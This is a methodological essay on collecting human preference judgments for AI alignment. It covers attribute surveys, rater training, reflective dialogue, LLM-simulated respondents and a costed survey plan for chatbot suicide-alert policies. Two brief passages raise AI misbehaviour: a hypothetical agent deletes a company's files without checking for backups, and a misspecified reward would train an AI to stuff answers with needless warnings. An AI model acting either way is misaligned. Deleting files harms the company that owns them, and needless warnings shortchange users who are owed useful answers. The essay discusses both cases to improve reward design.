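People also use thresholds. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a model that transforms each attribute and then adds up the results. The transformation can be a step instead of a straight line, and it can depend on another attribute. They fitted the model separately to each participant in two of Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies, with 15 and 40 people, and tested it on choices they hadn't used for fitting.

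| Model | First kidney study | Second kidney study | Simulated people who use thresholds and similar rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

With real people, the more flexible two-stage model predicted choices hardly any better than logistic regression, but it gave a different account of how some of them decide. For one participant, whether a patient had one dependent or none mattered far more than whether the patient had two or one, and the years of life the patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression missed both patterns, yet its accuracy for this participant was 76%, against 78% for the two-stage model.

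A weighted sum predicts choices well enough, but it becomes riskier when an AI is trained to maximise it. Suppose raters want a medical answer to contain one clear warning and see no value in a second. If they only compare answers with one warning to answers with none, a weighted sum can predict their choices perfectly. But it also values five warnings five times as highly as one, so training would favour answers full of warnings. A health economist would guard against this by including several levels of the attribute and estimating a separate weight for each, which takes more answers from raters. Cousins and colleagues' model can learn a step in value without being told where it is, but it also needs comparisons on both sides of the step.

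### Which questions suit attributes?

Attributes seem adequate when people can understand the choice without reading an AI answer. For example, a developer could ask how many harmless requests a chatbot may wrongly refuse to block one dangerous request, or whether it should alert someone when a user seems suicidal, given how often it would be mistaken. A survey can describe these policies in a table, much as health surveys describe treatments, and vary each attribute separately. The attributes should be consequences that people can picture, because broad principles such as fairness can be interpreted in too many ways.

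Attributes also suit features that a rewrite can change without altering the rest of the answer, such as layout. Most people in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A chatbot can adapt to a user's preferred layout after a few choices, without learning anything about that person's politics.

People need to judge whole answers when the value of one part depends on the rest. Two replies about a poor prognosis can both pass a checklist for honesty and kindness, yet a patient might take them very differently. In advice to someone thinking of confronting her brother, a sentence that helps in one reply may sound like an accusation in another.

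*JudgmentBench* (2026) gives some evidence that people notice things in whole answers that rubric scores don't capture. Human judges favoured the higher-quality of two outputs 66.9% of the time when they compared them directly, and 54.2% when they scored them against a rubric. Ties on the rubric counted as half, which pulls the second figure towards 50%. Even so, a rubric that so often fails to separate better outputs from worse ones is a poor substitute for asking people which answer they prefer.

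## How could an AI team use a small budget of judgments?

A team that can collect only 2,000 careful judgments needs each one to be informative. It can choose better questions, and it can also change how it asks them, for example by training the raters or having them talk through their reasons. But this help may change the raters' values instead of just clarifying them.

### Teaching people how to judge

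Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's old files without checking for a backup, and nobody turns out to need them. A rater who judges the result may approve, but one who judges the decision won't. If a training method assumes raters are making one kind of judgment when they are making the other, the method will learn the wrong rewards.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could get people to judge in the way the training method assumes. People compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle, which lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. For example, one path might go three squares away from the destination and collect two coins, while another goes three squares towards it and collects none. The first path has the higher score so far, −1 against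 −3, but the second shows better decisions, because the detour loses six points for moves, three out and three back, to gain two for coins.

In one experiment, the researchers showed either each path's points or the points lost through its bad decisions next to the path. In others, they taught people to calculate one of these numbers beforehand, or changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

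| Change | People per group | Did answers move towards points? | Did answers move towards decision quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| A different question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

Answers that fitted the assumed rule didn't always produce better rewards. Rewards learned from the answers of people trained to judge by points led to good driving less often than rewards learned from the answers of untrained people. In a version of the game with random tunnels, one question moved answers towards a rule the researchers hadn't intended. The groups were small, and the statistical tests appear to treat up to 50 answers from one person as independent, so some weaker effects may be due to chance.

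Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is plausible in this game, because the researchers had told everyone what a coin and a move were worth, but questions of value have no set scores to teach. A team that trains raters to judge an agent's decisions and ignore its results has already decided that luck shouldn't count, and some raters might disagree. The raters' answers will also look more consistent, because they are all applying the same lesson.

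### Talking it through

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used conversation instead of training. They asked 21 people whether a software agent picking apples in a shared orchard was behaving respectfully. GPT-3.5 showed each person a few contrasting examples, asked for explanations, guessed which features mattered to that person and suggested others to consider. It then asked about the case where its prediction was least certain. A language model used the whole conversation to judge new cases.

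It was right 68% of the time with the discussion of features and 59% without it, where guessing scores 50%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk, and the discussion raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. With so few people, the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

The conversations used only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, but those in the second study lasted 18 minutes on average. People labeled 30 cases in about seven minutes, and a small neural network trained on one person's 30 labels reached 79%. A team should compare methods by the minutes they take rather than the number of labels. In the orchard, the conversation did better than a network trained on 30 of a person's labels, which reached only 59%. Pooling everyone's labels there gave a model no better than guessing, probably because people disagreed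 so much about what respect requires.

A more serious problem is that participants labelled the test cases after the conversation. Five of them said the system's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect means. If talking with GPT-3.5 convinces someone that picking up litter is respectful, the model will predict her later labels better, partly because it helped shape them. Researchers could measure this effect by having people label the same cases before and after the conversation, and comparing them with a group that labels the cases twice with no conversation in between.

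### Instructions or examples

People could also write down what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 received either a person's choices or their instructions and predicted that person's answers to 13 new pairs.

| What Claude knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
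|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices between hard-to-compare lotteries predicted about as well as the written instructions. Among people for whom one method worked better, only 56% picked that method, which is not clearly better than chance.

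The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which favours examples. Instructions may be more useful when a chatbot faces a situation unlike any it has seen. A team could combine the two by collecting choices, having a model summarise them as instructions, and letting people correct the summary. The choice of model may matter, because instructions written by GPT-5.4 predicted no better than people's own. When instructions and examples conflicted, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%.

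### Leaving the facts to measurement

A team can also save judgments by not asking people about things it can measure. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding test cases that raise ethical questions. One statistical model predicts what a design will do, such as how well a power grid serves neglected areas and at what cost. A second model learns from pairwise comparisons how much people value those results. In the larger power-grid test, a design has 40 settings but only four measured results, so the second model has much less to learn. The method then looks for a new pair of cases that would reduce its uncertainty and that people would probably rate highly.

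It found up to twice as many highly rated cases as the alternatives. But in the main experiments GPT-4o made the comparisons, following priorities the researchers had written into its prompt, such as neglected areas first and cost second. This is good evidence that the method can recover a simple rule from a consistent judge. Parashar and colleagues also assume that people's values are stable and that researchers already know which results matter, so a team's first survey would have to check both assumptions.

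### A plan for 2,000 judgments

The plan below is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. Suppose a team wants to know when a chatbot should alert somebody because a user seems suicidal. Four attributes describe each possible policy:

- how many of every 100 users in danger it raises an alert for (20, 40, 60 or 80)
- how many false alarms it raises for each correct alert (1, 3, 10 or 30)
- who receives the alert (a contact the user has named, a crisis service or the police)
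- whether the chatbot tells the user first

This makes 96 policies and 4,560 possible pairs. Twenty people take part in a pilot, and another 100 take the main survey.

| Type of question | Judgments | Per person | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot choices | 200 | 10 | Find misunderstandings and get rough weights |
| Main choices | 1,200 | 12 | Estimate the weights |
| Exact repeats | 100 | 1 | Measure inconsistency |
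| Reworded or reordered repeats | 100 | 1 | Detect effects of presentation |
| One option plainly better | 100 | 1 | Detect careless answers |
| Strength of preference | 300 | 3 | Check the size of the weights |

At one minute each and $15 an hour, the 2,000 judgments would cost $500. If each took a specialist twenty minutes at $100 an hour, they would cost about $67,000.

The pilot may show that people don't understand the numbers. *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* ran a pilot with 202 members of the public and 100 doctors, and also had participants explain key concepts in their own words. Some misunderstood how often the tests give correct results, so the researchers added a lesson on denominators and a quiz. People who judge false alarms may need a similar lesson. Such a lesson is easier to defend than teaching raters to ignore luck,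 because it explains the question without favouring an answer.

### Are 1,200 choices enough?

A common rule of thumb, from the market researchers Johnson and Orme, is that the number of choices should be at least 500 times the largest number of levels of any attribute, divided by the number of options in each choice. With two options and four levels, the team needs 500 × 4 / 2 = 1,000 choices. Each false-alarm rate would then appear in about 500 of the options people see.

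*Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch* used the rule to set a minimum of 75 women per group, but mentions Orme's advice to at least double such minimums. Sawtooth Software's *Sample Size Rule of Thumb for Choice-Based Conjoint (CBC)* likewise calls 500 appearances per level a bare minimum and 1,000 safer. Reaching 1,000 in this survey would take 2,000 main choices, the whole budget. The team could halve that number by using two levels per attribute, but then it couldn't tell whether going from one false alarm to three matters as much as going from ten to thirty.

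The team would use an efficient design to pick 1,000 of the 1,200 main choices and draw the other 200 pairs at random. It would first fit its model without the random pairs, then use them to test the model's predictions. If the model predicts 75% of them correctly, the margin of error is about 6 points. The team can then refit the model on all 1,200 choices.

The rule doesn't account for how much people care about each attribute or how consistently they choose. *Medical Brain Drain*, a survey of Italian medical students, points out that a formal calculation would need assumptions about both, but the team is running its own survey partly to learn these things. The team can still make a rough calculation. Suppose every question shows two different false-alarm rates and most questions split people fairly evenly. The team then gets 200 direct comparisons of each pair of rates, plus indirect comparisons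 through the other rates. From these, it can estimate the difference in value between two rates to within about 0.2 units, or 5 percentage points in the share choosing each.

If the value of that difference also varies between people, with a standard deviation of 1, the margin for the average grows to about 0.28. Asking the same 100 people more questions could never bring it below 0.2, so recruiting more people is better than lengthening the survey. If the team wants separate results for clinicians and the public, each group needs its own 1,000 choices to meet the rule.

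### What the checks can detect

If 80 of the 100 exact repeats get the same answer, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true rate of agreement is probably between 72% and 88%. If all the questions were equally hard, the chance q that a person picks the option she usually prefers would satisfy

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8

which gives q = 0.89. Allowing for the margin of error, q could be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.94.

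The repeated questions can also help the team tell disagreement from indecision. Suppose 60% of people choose the first policy in a typical repeated question. Two people picked at random then agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If people give the same answer both times in 80% of cases, more than half of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between people. If they do so in only 55% of cases, nearly all of it comes from people being unsure.

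The team can learn very little about an individual from one repeated question, so it should keep in the analysis people who change their answer. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* notes that researchers have no agreed way of handling these respondents.

The reworded repeats are a fairly weak test. A drop in agreement from 80% on exact repeats to 68% on reworded ones would be no larger than its margin of error. The team can get a second test without collecting more answers by randomising the wording of the main choices. Half the respondents would read how many users in danger a policy catches, and the other half how many it misses. With 600 choices in each version, the team could detect a shift of about 6 points if all the answers were independent. The real threshold is higher because each person gives twelve answers. The team could then use the repeats to check whether people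 who change their answers tend to change in the same direction. If 32 people change, a split of 22 to 10 would be borderline evidence that they do.

For the question with a plainly better option, the two policies should differ only in their false alarms. If they also differed in how many users they catch, someone who objects to all alerts might sincerely prefer the policy that catches fewer. If the better policy leads by 3 units of value, about 5 of 100 careful people will still choose the other one. *Understanding the Impact of Different Modes of Information Provision on Preferences* used a fitted model to predict the failure rate in a similar way. *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda* kept the answers of students who chose the worse option, who made up between 3% and 8% of each profession. If 12 of the team's 100 respondents fail, the best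 guess is that about 16% of people click at random, but the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 30%.

To measure strength of preference without asking about willingness to pay, the team could ask which of two improvements matters more, such as catching 60 users in every 100 instead of 40, or cutting false alarms from ten to three. With six questions, each gets 50 answers and has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. The team can compare these answers with the ones implied by the main choices. If the main choices imply that the extra detection is worth 0.9 units and the cut in false alarms is worth 0.5, but 35 of the 50 people say the cut matters more, either the logistic formula doesn't fit or people are interpreting the two kinds of question differently.

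### Asking a model first

The team needs rough weights even to choose the pilot questions, and it can estimate them by having a language model cheaply answer thousands of draft questions. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) simulated 200 active users of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. GPT-5.1 used each user's past posts to choose one monitor from each of 16 pairs, giving 3,200 choices in total. The resulting weights looked sensible, favoring OLED screens over the alternative and 4K resolution over 8K.

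Xuan and colleagues tested the simulations by having them predict, from a user's earlier posts, which of two features the user preferred. They report an accuracy of 87.73% on 163 posts that stated such a preference, although their count of 149 correct predictions would make it 91%. Both figures cover only one feature at a time. The real users never faced the 16 choices, so the simulated trade-offs haven't been checked against real ones. The fitted model also has a constant of 0.795, which should be near zero because each feature appeared equally often on both sides of the comparison. Its size suggests the simulations favoured whichever monitor came first.

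Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) compared simulations with people in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*. They repeated six published political surveys with five language models, giving each simulated respondent the background of a real one and, where the records allowed, the same questions. The models often got the direction of an effect right but were much worse at estimating its size. Their typical error was often more than 5 percentage points, about as large as the usual effect in such surveys. Results for subgroups were even less accurate, and no model predicted individuals' choices well enough to pass the researchers' test. Switching models often changed the results by more than sampling error would explain.

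All the models did match how often people chose options with each attribute level, but that test is easy to pass. If a model chose at random, each level of a two-level attribute would appear in about 50% of its chosen options, and each level of a ten-level attribute in about 10%, so its shares would still correlate strongly with people's. The models may also have seen the published results in training. But Hung and colleagues deliberately used cheap models, and stronger ones might do better.

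Stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily help models with questions of value. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) posed a choice between two kidney patients, one of whom had harmed their own health by, for example, heavy drinking. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient. Models answering as study participants made that choice only 24.7% of the time without reasoning and 9.4% with it, and mostly chose at random between the patients. The models' choices may well be fairer, but a designer who relied on them might conclude that past behaviour hardly matters and drop it from the survey.

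Simulations can also understate how much people differ. *Beyond Averages* (2026) used unpublished data on instant noodle purchases in Korea, which models are unlikely to have memorised. The models reproduced average preferences reasonably well but missed the variation and extremes in how much people bought. Prompting them to reason made the match worse.

The safest use of simulated answers is to find out which level of an attribute most people probably prefer. *Understanding the Impact of Different Modes of Information Provision on Preferences* designed its newborn screening survey by assuming small weights in the expected direction, mainly to limit the number of questions with an obvious answer. The team could set similar weights by asking several models, swapping the order of the options, and then replace those weights with estimates from the pilot. It should not pool the simulated answers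 with the pilot answers, because if it added 5,000 simulated answers to the pilot's 200, 96% of the data would be simulated.

### When to revise, continue or stop

The team should set its rules before it sees the answers, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. It should also pause after the first 30 people. If six of them chose the plainly worse policy when the pilot weights predicted one or two, the team can fix the question with 1,260 judgments left.

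The team should revise the questions if the wording changes which policy ranks first, or if the answers about strength contradict the weights. More answers to the same questions would not help. Revised questions need a new pilot, even a small one, because the old weights may no longer apply.

If the checks look fine but the result is too close to call, the team needs more answers. Suppose one policy leads another by 0.2 units, with a margin of error of 0.28, and they differ only in their false alarms. The model predicts that 55% of people would choose the leader, but the true share could be between 48% and 62%. Settling which policy is ahead would take about twice as many people, or another 1,800 judgments. The team may reasonably decide that such a small lead isn't worth the money.

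With a lead of 0.6 units, the predicted share is 65% and the range is 58% to 71%, so the team can stop if both wordings give the same winner. It can also stop if people firmly disagree, for example if they give the same answer when asked again 80% of the time but agree with each other only 52% of the time. More answers won't make them agree, so the team has to decide whose view the chatbot should follow or whether users can choose. If people contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other, even after the team has improved the wording, they probably have no settled view for a survey to measure.
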